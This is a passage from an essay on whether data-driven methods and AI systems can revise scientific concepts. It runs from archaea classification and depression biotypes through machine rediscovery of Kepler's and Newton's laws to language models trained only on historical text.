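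Woese's purpose has been more useful in research. Biologists who saw archaea as relatives of eukaryotes had a reason to look in them for simpler versions of the machinery in human cells, and they found many. Microbiologists also came to prefer his method. In 2001 *Bergey's Manual*, their standard reference on bacterial classification, changed the basis of its classification from visible and chemical features to ribosomal RNA.

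### Asgard archaea

In 2015 researchers found a new group of archaea in deep-sea mud without seeing or growing a cell. They sequenced the DNA in the mud and used computers to assemble the pieces into genomes, a method called metagenomics. The group, now known as the Asgard archaea, has hundreds of genes that biologists had previously found only in eukaryotes. *Asgard archaea* (Schleper and Rodrigues-Oliveira, 2026) describes them as the closest known prokaryotic relatives of eukaryotes. On the usual account, one of their ancestors joined with a bacterium about two billion years ago to form the first eukaryotic cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy.

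This has reopened the question of how many domains there are. In a three-domain tree, archaea and eukaryotes are sister groups, each descended from its own ancestor. In a two-domain tree, eukaryotes branch off from within the archaea. Mayr's earlier scheme also had two groups, but it placed archaea with bacteria rather than with eukaryotes.

Forterre (2025), in *Extensive lateral gene transfer between proto‐eukaryotes and Heimdallarchaeia suggests their close association*, defends the classification of bacteria, archaea and eukaryotes as three separate domains. He recalls that he and his colleagues re-examined the 36 proteins used to build the first Asgard tree. When they analysed the proteins one at a time, only 10 placed eukaryotes beside Asgard archaea, and leaving out a single protein moved eukaryotes out of the Asgard group in the combined tree. He also objects that a later dataset contained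 331 archaeal genomes, 175 of them Asgard, but only 14 from eukaryotes, because an unbalanced sample can distort a tree. He thinks that early eukaryotes and Asgard archaea exchanged genes, which makes them look more closely related than they are.

The most recent large analysis favours an Asgard origin. In *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested rival hypotheses about the origins of genes already present in the last common ancestor of all eukaryotes. They found that Asgard archaea were the main source for most of the systems that eukaryotes share. This does not rule out gene exchange, but it makes Forterre's position harder to hold, because exchange would now have to account for a large Asgard contribution.

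Even if all biologists accepted the two-domain tree, they could still disagree about the classification. Van der Gulik and colleagues accept that eukaryotes arose from an archaeon and a bacterium but want to keep three domains because the merger produced a new type of cell. They say that both partners contributed equally, which fits poorly with the 2026 result, but their main point does not depend on this claim. As of 2026, most of the evidence supports an Asgard ancestor, and the number of domains depends partly on whether biologists count branches or types of cell.

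### How far the kinds of life changed

A new kind counts as conceptual change if it partly overlaps an old kind and the two carry conflicting expectations. By this test, the discovery of archaea in 1977 was an addition, because every archaeon is a prokaryote. Mayr could therefore welcome the discovery and keep his division of life into two empires.

Researchers later worked out the order of branching and found that archaea are closer to eukaryotes than to bacteria. A kind made up of archaea and eukaryotes therefore crosses the old kind "prokaryote": both include the archaea, but neither contains the other. Biologists still use "prokaryote" to mean a cell without a nucleus, and that sense does not conflict with the new kind. But Woese and Fox observed that biologists generally treated prokaryotes as a branch of the family tree. Biologists therefore expected any two prokaryotes to be more closely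 related to each other than to a human being, and they had to give up the kind in that sense.

The tree of life therefore passes the test at one point, although the break was much smaller than Copernicus's. Stanier in 1957 could have understood the sentence "some prokaryotes are more closely related to us than to other prokaryotes", even if he would have thought it false. The two-domain tree would change the status of "archaea" as the earlier work changed that of "prokaryote", because some archaea would be more closely related to us than to other archaea.

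A clustering program given the table of similarities would have returned the three groups of 1977. Given the visible features of cells, it would have put methanogens with bacteria, as microbiologists did. Given whole genomes, with every gene counted equally, it might well have put them there too, because most of the methanogen genes that could be assigned were closer to bacterial ones. A far larger dataset could therefore have supported the older grouping. Woese trusted ribosomal RNA because microbes can pass many of their genes to distant species but seem rarely to exchange this one. That reason came from a theory of how genes evolve. The revision also required a decision that the primary groups should follow ancestry, and independent evidence from membranes and enzymes that the groups were real.

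### Depression and brain scans

Psychiatrists diagnose depression by its symptoms. The American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, requires at least five of nine symptoms over two weeks, and one of the five must be low mood or loss of interest. There are 256 ways to have five or more of the nine, and 29 of them include neither of those two, which leaves

256 − 29 = 227

combinations that qualify. Two patients with the same diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. Many researchers suspect that such a group mixes several disorders. Around 2010 the US National Institute of Mental Health began a programme, the Research Domain Criteria, that encouraged scientists to study brain systems and behaviour without starting from the diagnoses.

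In 2017 Andrew Drysdale, Conor Liston and their colleagues reported finding four "biotypes" of depression in brain scans. They formed the groups from 220 patients, out of a full sample of 1,188 patients and healthy volunteers. Each patient lay in a scanner without a task while the researchers recorded how activity in different brain regions rose and fell together, which gave about 33,000 connections per person. They selected connections that correlated with symptoms, then used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of connections that best matches a weighted sum of symptoms. Two such sums of connections gave each patient a position on a plane, and clustering divided the patients into four groups.

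Programs trained to recognise the biotypes from scans did so with 82 to 93 per cent sensitivity and specificity. The biotypes also helped to predict which of 154 patients would improve after magnetic stimulation of the brain.

Richard Dinga and his colleagues repeated the procedure in 2019 on 187 Dutch patients with depression or anxiety. They too found very high correlations between connections and symptoms, and the clustering favoured three groups. They then checked whether chance alone could produce these results. To test the correlations, they shuffled the data to remove any real link between scans and symptoms, then repeated the whole analysis, including the selection of connections. To test the clusters, they compared them with those the method finds in a single smooth cloud of points. Neither the correlations nor the clusters were statistically significant.

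The selection step explains much of this. With 33,000 connections and 17 symptoms, there are about 560,000 pairs, so a correlation strong enough to arise by chance only once in 200 tries would turn up about 2,800 times. An analyst who keeps the strongest pairs and then measures how well they correlate in the same patients is almost certain to find a high correlation. Clustering methods can also divide any set of points into groups, whether or not distinct groups exist.

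The 2019 result shows that the procedure can produce convincing groups where there may be none, so the four biotypes of 2017 need much stronger evidence before anyone uses them to revise a diagnosis. The result does not rule out biotypes of depression, because the Dutch patients differed from the original ones and Dinga's group did not test the link with magnetic stimulation.

Later work relied more on theory. In 2024 Leonardo Tozzi, Leanne Williams and their colleagues studied 801 untreated patients with depression or anxiety. They scored each patient on a set of brain circuits that earlier research had linked to these disorders, rather than searching every connection, and found six groups. The groups differed in symptoms, in performance on cognitive tests and, among 250 patients who were then treated, in response to drugs or behavioural therapy. These differences are better evidence for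 the groups than the clustering alone, though other researchers still need to find the same six groups in new patients.

### Who leads the revision

Konstantin Genin and colleagues argued in 2024 that people still play the "leading role" in revising psychiatric concepts, because researchers bring the commitments of a paradigm to their work. Champion, who reports the argument, counts it among those whose proponents infer too much from what goes into a program. She thinks these proponents often confuse automating science with advancing it, and ignore what people and machines can learn together.

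The depression studies support Genin and colleagues' view of who leads. Drysdale's team gave the clustering program only people diagnosed with depression, so every group it formed was a subgroup of depression. Even if all four biotypes had proved real, they would have counted as additions under the test. Someone had to widen the sample before a program could form a group that crossed the old boundaries. Brett Clementz and colleagues did this in 2016 for psychosis, which involves losing touch with reality. They pooled about 700 patients with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a condition between the two, measured their thinking, eye movements and brain responses, and found three groups, each of which included all three diagnoses.

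Those groups do cross the old kinds, and they were derived from the data. But conflicting expectations are hard to find. A doctor expects a patient diagnosed with bipolar disorder to have episodes of mania, while a researcher expects a member of a group to perform a certain way on laboratory tests, and one patient can meet both expectations. At present the case is closer to Pluto's than to Copernicus's. That could change if treatments based on the groups became incompatible with treatments based on the diagnoses.

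Champion's objection also has some force. The people who chose the patients and measurements did not produce the result alone, just as Woese did not invent archaea by choosing to study RNA. In psychiatry, though, no program has yet given researchers evidence as hard to explain away as the methanogens.

### AlphaFold and the shapes of proteins

AlphaFold has changed its field more than any attempt to find biotypes has changed its own. By 2022 its public database held predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. Laboratories had measured fewer than 200,000 by the time DeepMind built the program. In 2024 two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

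Biologists could also use the database to revise their classification of proteins. They divide proteins into domains, which are parts that fold independently, and sort these by shape and ancestry. In 2024, Andy Lau and colleagues reported using other programs to find nearly 365 million domains in AlphaFold's predictions. After they removed near-duplicates, 77 per cent of those left resembled known families. The rest included thousands of new folds, or basic shapes.

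By the test for conceptual change, these folds are additions, as Neptune was. Adding a new fold doesn't move any members out of the old ones, and biologists can describe it in terms they already use, such as helices, sheets and the order in which the chain connects them. So even a database this large did not change the field's existing kinds.

AlphaFold's success depended on that stability. Since 1994 biologists have run a contest in which competitors predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Because everyone agreed on what a correct answer would be, the contest could show that AlphaFold worked. Nobody could have run such a contest for the primary groups of life in 1976, because the accepted answer would have classed Woese's methanogens as bacteria.

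## Machines set to find the laws of planetary motion

Physicists have agreed on the laws of planetary motion for three centuries, apart from Einstein's small corrections. Since the 1970s, researchers have therefore tested machines built to discover laws by giving them records of orbits and checking whether they arrive at the known answer. How much a success proves depends on what the designers supplied, and some supplied concepts that Copernicus or Newton had to invent.

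### BACON and Kepler's third law

Pat Langley described a program called BACON in 1977. It took a table of numbers and looked for a combination of the columns that stayed constant. If two quantities rose together, BACON tried their ratio, and if one rose as the other fell, it tried their product. These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to go round, P. With the earth's values as units:

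| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these and gets D³/P², which is constant to about one part in a thousand.

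The table already assumes Copernican astronomy, because it lists distances from the sun and includes the earth as a planet. Ptolemy's astronomy did neither. A follower of Ptolemy could at best have listed each body's distance from the earth (D) and the average time it takes to go round the zodiac (P). For the sun, Mercury and Venus, P is one year, although Ptolemy placed them at different distances. No combination of powers of D and P is constant across such a table, so BACON's rules would have found no law.

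Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, class BACON with systems that extract equations from data without the principles behind them. Its successors use symbolic regression, a search through formulas built from given variables and operations that favours the short and accurate ones. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) applied one such program, AI Feynman, to the orbit of Mars. One of the formulas it reports is, after rounding,

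r = (0.0274 sin λ + 0.0555 cos λ + 0.6639)^(−1.0007),

where r is the distance of Mars from the sun and λ its direction. If the exponent were exactly −1, this would be an ellipse with the sun at one focus and an eccentricity of

√(0.0274² + 0.0555²) / 0.6639 ≈ 0.093,

which is the right value for Mars. The formula is short because both r and λ are measured from the sun.

### SciNet and the view from the earth

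*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) introduces SciNet, a neural network that started from what an astronomer on the earth can see. An encoder compresses these observations into a few numbers, and a decoder answers questions using only those numbers. If the answers are good, the numbers must contain whatever matters about the system, and a researcher can then try to work out what they represent.

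Iten and colleagues simulated 3,665 weekly observations of the directions of the sun and Mars as seen from the earth, covering Copernicus's lifetime. Their neural network, SciNet, received the two angles for one week and had to predict them for up to fifty weeks. Its typical error was below 0.4 per cent of a full circle, or about 1.4°. Its two internal numbers were weighted sums of the angles of the earth and Mars as seen from the sun. Iten and colleagues concluded that the network had switched to a sun-centred description.

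SciNet's design largely determined this result. The program had two internal numbers, and each could change only by a fixed amount every week. The simulated planets moved in circles at constant speed, so the angles φ_E and φ_M also grew by a fixed amount each week, whereas the direction of Mars from the earth changed at a varying rate and sometimes reversed. Weighted sums of φ_E and φ_M are essentially the only numbers that meet the condition and still determine what an observer on the earth will see. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (Li, Gu and Wu, 2024) repeated the test with another program and stated explicitly that the hidden concepts must change uniformly over time. Neither angle changes uniformly on the planets' real orbits, which are elliptical.

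There is also reason to doubt that the result favours Copernicus, since Ptolemy's system can give the same directions. It has a large circle round the earth that turns with φ_M and an epicycle that turns in step with the sun, instead of two orbits round the sun. The angles are the same in both systems. The input even contained one of them, because the sun as seen from the earth lies at φ_E + 180°. So SciNet recovered two steadily growing angles that astronomers had used since antiquity, and the claim that they are "heliocentric" comes from the people who plotted them against sun-centred angles. Separating two steady motions from one irregular one is still an achievement for a network given no formula.

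### Gravitation from the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, tried to find the gravitational force, which Kepler's laws do not mention. They used the positions of 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained their model on the first thirty years and kept the last three to test it.

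The network uses the separation between each pair of bodies to compute a vector, which it applies to one body, and applies the opposite vector to the other. It predicts each body's acceleration by adding up the vectors acting on it and dividing the total by an adjustable number for that body. The opposite vectors build in Newton's third law and the division builds in his second, so the only law left to learn was the rule for computing the vectors. After training, the predicted accelerations were off by about 0.2 per cent.

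Lemos and colleagues then applied symbolic regression to the learned rule. Out of more than a hundred million candidate formulas, the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law of gravitation,

**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r**/r³,

where **r** is the arrow from one body to the other. The adjustable numbers matched the known masses with an average error of about 9 per cent. When Lemos and colleagues put the formula in place of the network and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 per cent. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from.

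The worst mass estimates were for bodies that hardly pull on anything else, such as Mercury and Venus. A body's mass cancels out of its own motion under gravity, so it can't be inferred from the body's orbit.

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the result was only possible because they built in Newton's second and third laws and the assumption that space has no preferred direction. They call the data observations, but the data come from HORIZONS, a NASA service that computes positions from a gravitational model fitted to observations, so the law of gravitation had already shaped the data. The study is good evidence that a machine can find the law of gravitation when it is given the rest of Newton's mechanics, but Newton had to work out the laws of motion too.

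### A program that defines its own quantities

*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) gives its program much less physics to start with. The program worked from 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs, inclined planes and, in some cases, celestial bodies that attract one another. It could read positions, lengths and times, with some random error. It could add, subtract, multiply, divide, raise to whole powers and take rates of change. It started with no concept of mass, force or energy.

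In each trial the program selects an experiment and a few of its existing concepts, then searches for a combination that stays constant or equals zero. A combination that stays constant in one experiment becomes a new concept for use in later searches. A relation that holds in several experiments becomes a general law. If a general law fails in a new experiment, the program tries to repair it by adding a term. For example, it found that the total kinetic energy of balls stays the same when they collide elastically. That law fails when a spring is attached, so the program added a term for the spring's energy. It later added terms for gravity and arrived at the conservation of energy. On average it ended with about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law.

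The program defined a ball's mass by hanging the ball from a standard spring and measuring how far the spring stretched, which gives gravitational mass. In some runs it instead used the rate at which a ball bounces on a spring, which gives inertial mass. The program detected that the two always agree and kept only one. A procedure that removes duplicates would discard the equality from which Einstein began developing general relativity, although nothing in 46 experiments of Newtonian mechanics could have shown why it mattered.

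Fang and colleagues describe their system, AI-Newton, as having no prior physical knowledge, which is too strong. Its list of object types puts small balls and heavenly bodies together under "ball". In Aristotle's physics the heavens and the earth followed different laws, and treating a planet and a stone as the same kind of thing was one of the largest changes of the scientific revolution. Fang and colleagues built that change into the system when they declared its data. AI-Newton also repairs laws in a way that resembles normal science. When a law fails, the program extends it, and it has no step for giving up the concepts in which the law is written.

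### A transformer that predicts orbits

All the systems described above had some physics, or a strong hint of it, built into their design. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, has almost none. It learns to predict the next item in a sequence, and many people hope that a transformer trained on enough data will also learn the laws that produced the sequence.

Accurate prediction of an orbit cannot settle whether a machine has found the law behind it. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give a simple example. Suppose one attractive force weakens with the square of the distance and another grows in proportion to it, and both have strength 1 at distance 1. An object that starts there, moving sideways at speed 1, follows the same circle at the same pace under either force. Nobody could tell from a recording of that motion, however long or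 exact, which force is acting. Releasing the object from rest at distance 2 would distinguish them, because its acceleration would be 1/4 under the first force and 2 under the second.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, devised a way to test a model on more than its predictions. They first simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals as a sequence. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as words. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had predicted that every planet would stay in place. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

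By Newton's mechanics, everything about a planet's future follows from its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. No method can generalise from data alone, as the no free lunch theorems imply, so the way a network fills in missing cases reveals its inductive bias. If the transformer had learned Newton's mechanics, it should fill them in according to the state. Vafa and colleagues call their test an inductive bias probe, and it works like this:

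1. Make up a simple quantity that depends only on the state, and write down its value for 100 orbits.
2. Train a copy of the transformer briefly on those 100 examples.
3. Do this for 100 different made-up quantities, which gives 100 retrained copies.
4. Ask every copy for its predictions on the same set of new orbits.
5. For each pair of new orbits, measure how far the copies' predictions differ, and compare this with an "oracle", a simple method that receives the true state.

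For a pair of orbits x and y, the difference is the average over the copies of

(m(x) − m(y))²,

where m(x) is a copy's prediction for x. Suppose three copies predict 3, 7 and 5 for x, and 3, 6 and 5 for y. The average is (0 + 1 + 0)/3, or one third, so these copies treat the two orbits almost alike. If x and y have nearly the same state, that is what Newton's mechanics requires. If their states are very different, the copies should usually disagree about them. The made-up quantities have no importance in themselves. They only show which orbits the network groups together when it has to guess.

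The transformer grouped orbits in a way that had little in common with Newton's. The model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then asked for the force directly. They retrained the transformer on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest pointed in the wrong directions. Next they retrained it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions, using five different samples. The correct law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The regression returned a different formula each time, including

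F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

Three of the five equations do not contain the distance. The same regression returned Newton's law for every sample when it was applied to the oracle's predictions.

The comparison is not quite even, because the oracle knew the masses while the transformer saw only positions. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so a planet's mass did not affect the sequence and could not be inferred from it. Vafa and colleagues partly corrected for this by supplying two known forces from every test system, which fix the scale. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both visibly move. It did no better, yielding the formula F ∝ m₁/exp(r). They rescaled the forces in our own solar system so that mass did not matter, and those predictions failed as well. The missing masses therefore cannot explain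 the whole result.

Vafa and colleagues say that the transformer behaves as if it made a different law for each sample. But all five formulas describe one network with the same weights. If the network's predictions follow no short formula, symbolic regression will return a different poor approximation for each sample. It is safer to conclude that the predictions followed no simple law of force.

A second experiment suggests that such a network may instead learn only what it needs to predict the next step. Vafa and colleagues trained several networks on the moves of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's pieces, and almost every move the networks then chose was legal. When retrained to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Something similar could explain the result for orbits,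 because a network can predict a planet's next position from the shape of its path without representing a force.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five solar systems. The models were given ten values of the force, without being told what the values represented, and mostly failed to fill in the remaining 440. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this small test is weak evidence of what language models can do now.

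### What made a transformer represent forces

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues reported the opposite result in *From Kepler to Newton*, after making three changes to the training. They first examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, using a linear probe, which looks for a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that matches a known quantity. The fit is measured by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. For a planet's coordinates, it was only about 0.86. The network treated neighbouring bins as unrelated words, so it had to learn from scratch that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It had learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not accurately compute the distance between two bodies.

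The first change was therefore to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This let small errors build up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. The second change was to add random noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to handle its own errors. It predicted orbits more accurately than the version with bins, but it still did not represent forces precisely.

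The third change was to how far back the network could look. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + **a**(t)Δt²,

where **r** is the planet's position and **a** its acceleration. The last two positions fix everything except **a**, and **a** depends only on where the planet is now. Liu and colleagues trained one network that saw up to 100 earlier positions and one that saw just two:

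| Positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The network represented the ellipse, as Kepler did, and continued the curve when it could use many past positions. When it was limited to two, it could not fit an ellipse, so it represented the force instead.

The network with the longer memory predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A researcher choosing between the two networks by their errors would have kept Kepler's and discarded Newton's. Liu and colleagues preferred Newton's because they wanted a network that learned forces, and they tried a memory of two positions because they knew Newton's equation relates three successive positions.

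Liu and colleagues regard this as a very general assumption, that the future depends on the present and not on a long history. It is certainly weaker than the two laws that Lemos and colleagues built in. But the choice of two positions comes from Newton. Someone who thought, like Aristotle, that a force determines a speed and not an acceleration might have allowed the network only the present position. Liu and colleagues also tried every length of memory, but that approach requires knowing that a force is worth looking for. They acknowledge that probing requires knowing in advance what to look for. Their orbits were also simpler than the earlier ones, with a single planet, a fixed sun of constant mass and one time step.

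Newer work suggests that the problem is not fully solved. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and added physical information in other ways, for example by training the network to report a planet's angular momentum as well as its next position. This reduced the average error of its forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14 in squared units of the earth's distance from the sun, though results varied a lot between training runs. They also retrained nine versions on a few forces and compared the predicted directions with the true ones by cosine, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is a right angle. The plain version scored 0.34. The best version, which used positions measured from the star and had an extra training goal about how its representation changes over time, scored 0.54. Here too, the version that best predicted the directions of forces did not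 give the most accurate forecasts under ordinary conditions. The force test used only one training run per version, so the exact figures may change.

### Whether any machine changed its kinds

None of these systems is known to have regrouped the objects it was given into kinds that cut across the old ones. BACON combined columns of a table, and Lemos and colleagues' network filled in a missing rule. AI-Newton went furthest, since it introduced concepts it was not given, mass and energy. But it defines every concept by a formula or a measuring procedure stated in terms it already has. Anyone who knows the starting vocabulary could therefore restate all its laws, at greater length, so its concepts cannot be incommensurable with that vocabulary. On Kuhn's account, students cannot learn "force" and "mass" this way, one definition at a time.

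The transformer is the odd case because it treated some orbits as similar even though Newton's mechanics separates them. But these groups would count as kinds only if they supported stable expectations about their members, and Vafa and colleagues found none that carried over to a new task.

Shalyt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI in physics as a whole. They list examples of machines finding new solutions and new equations, but put a question mark where an example of a new mathematical framework should go. They also argue that a network which only predicts cannot go through a crisis in Kuhn's sense, because its users can retrain it. That seems right about the network, but the scientists who use it could still have a crisis if its success showed that nature is more regular than their theory allows.

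Rediscovering a known law is weak evidence that data-driven methods can produce scientific revolutions. The designers knew the answer, so they knew which variables to record, how many internal numbers to allow the network and how much past data to give it. They also checked the output against a textbook, which is a reasonable way to test a method but is impossible for a law that nobody knows. A rediscovery shows that the method can reach the law from a given starting point, but not that the machine would have found that starting point itself.

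In a stricter test, researchers could fix a machine's design before seeing any results and give it only the directions in which the planets appear from the earth, with errors as large as those of the sixteenth century. They could then judge it on something the old astronomy got wrong, such as whether Venus goes through a full set of phases. But directions alone do not determine the phases, because they do not determine the sizes of Ptolemy's circles. To get the phases right, the machine would need an inductive bias towards putting all the orbits on a single scale, as Copernicus did, and a designer who gave it that bias would again have supplied the decisive idea.

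## Language models asked for a theory beyond their training

The training text of a modern language model contains far more science than BACON or SciNet received, and nobody has to choose its variables. But it also contains the famous theories themselves, so to test whether a model could have reached one by itself, researchers have to train it only on texts from before the breakthrough.

### The Einstein test

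Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis would take success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

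Hassabis's choice of cutoff year makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein started from the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, which he published in 1907, so the model could find it in its training texts. It would still have to discover that gravity curves space and time, and find the equations.

In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues published a fuller procedure, the Einstein Test. Developers first submit a system's design and training method. A committee then picks a past breakthrough and assembles training data from what scientists knew before it. Testers explain the problem scientists faced at the time and supply the results of any experiment the system requests, provided people could have done it then. The system passes if its theory is equivalent to or better than the historical one.

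The group warns that the testers' explanation must not steer the system towards the answer, but their own example would do so. For special relativity, they would ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this in 1905. It is a consequence of Einstein's theory, so asking the system to explain it reveals much of the answer.

### Models trained on old text

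*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1911 does not reliably remove its later knowledge, so several groups have trained models from scratch on old text.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained Machina Mirabilis, a language model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from before 1900. He hoped it would produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, by the Chinese journalist 张 (2026), reports that Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift and descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal.

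Asked about the photoelectric effect, the model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses. That sounds like the light quantum Einstein proposed in 1905, but Einstein also stated how much energy each quantum carries. On his theory, light of frequency ν releases electrons with energies up to

K = hν − W,

where h is Planck's constant and W the energy an electron needs to escape from the metal. Brighter light of the same colour should therefore release more electrons, but not faster ones. Nobody could derive this from the phrase "separate pulses". The model may also have picked the idea up from its training text, because Newton thought light was a stream of particles and nineteenth-century authors often discussed his view.

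Most of the model's other answers failed. 张 reports that it mainly imitated the wording of old texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

A larger model has a later cutoff. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. A common estimate of the cost of training is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives

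6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²²

operations, nearly fifty times as many as for Machina Mirabilis. Physicists had published relativity and quantum mechanics by 1930, so talkie cannot take Hassabis's test. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

They began with something simpler. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how surprising each was to the model. If the model gives probability P to a text of B bytes, its surprise in bits per byte is

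−(1/B) log₂ P.

Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Some later information leaked into the training text, although Levine and colleagues used a program to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases. An earlier version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. The leak may have come from modern books that libraries had misdated, or from modern introductions that publishers had added to old books.

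*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for such leaks in several historical models, using 2,344 events dated between 1700 and 2025. The models' surprise began to rise around their cutoff dates, as it should. But an average over thousands of events cannot rule out a leak about one theory, and a single modern footnote on relativity might be enough to invalidate the Einstein test.

### Small models and bad scans

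The failures of these models are hard to interpret because the models are weak in general. All of talkie's training text was originally on paper, and scanning software misreads old print. Levine and colleagues trained some models on pre-1931 texts that people had transcribed and others on the same texts as read by conventional software. For the same amount of computation, the models trained on the software's output learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as those trained on the transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer recognition software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which would invalidate the test.

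Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design, on modern web text. The twin did better than talkie on standard tests, and removing questions that made no sense from the viewpoint of 1930 closed only about half of the gap. They also showed models trained on old text a few Python programs and asked them to write new ones. The models solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. One model turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is remarkable for a model whose training text predates digital computers, but it is still very far from discovering general relativity.

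So Machina Mirabilis's failure to discover quantum mechanics is weak evidence about what a stronger model could do. Comparing it with a model of the same size trained on modern text would help here too. If the modern model cannot explain why the photoelectric effect points to light quanta, then the smaller range of ideas in the old texts is probably not the main problem.

Researchers may not be able to fix this by training much larger models. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text. Unless someone learns to train strong models on much less text, nobody will be able to give Hassabis's test to a model as capable as today's best.

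### Kepler's problem in disguise

Panchekha, in *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, gave a modern model Kepler's problem without using any old text, disguising the problem so that knowing about Kepler would not help.

He simulated thirty years of two planets orbiting a star, with orbits similar but not identical to those of Earth and Mars. He recorded the directions of the star, the outer planet and a distant pole star as seen from the inner planet, producing about 15,000 readings rounded to a thousandth of a degree. He removed the labels and told ChatGPT Pro that the numbers came from three probes in a "nanocircuit" experiment and that the underlying model was extremely simple and almost geometrical.

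The model found the yearly cycle and another of about 2.1 years, roughly the time Earth and Mars take to line up again with the sun. It then tried adding two circles by summing every pair of arrows, one from the centre of each circle to its edge. With radii of 1 and 1.52, like the orbits of Earth and Mars, the sums fill a ring with an inner radius of 0.52 and an outer radius of 2.52. The model's final report, given after 67 minutes, did not include elliptical orbits for the two planets.

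A lack of precision in Panchekha's data was not the obstacle. The error that made Kepler give up his circular orbit was 8 arcminutes (about 0.133°), more than 130 times the smallest difference the data could show.

Panchekha described the model's insight as "Copernican, but not Keplerian". Even this may overstate it, because adding two circles also gives Ptolemy's epicycle. He also had doubts about the task, because he had not told the model that the readings were angles on a sphere. After he gave it the answer, the model ran for another 41 minutes and reported that the data supported the answer, but it still could not reconstruct the readings.

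Kepler knew that he was studying planets, had Copernicus's arrangement of them, and believed that the sun drove them around. Panchekha had to withhold this help because any of it might have reminded the model of the answer. His experiment therefore tested whether a model can find a law from numbers alone, which Kepler did not do either. It was also a single attempt by one model, and stronger models have appeared since.

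*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, disguises known discoveries more lightly, restating them as puzzles without their technical terms. A model can then use more of its background knowledge, but it can also recognise the original discovery more easily.

### Zahavy's argument

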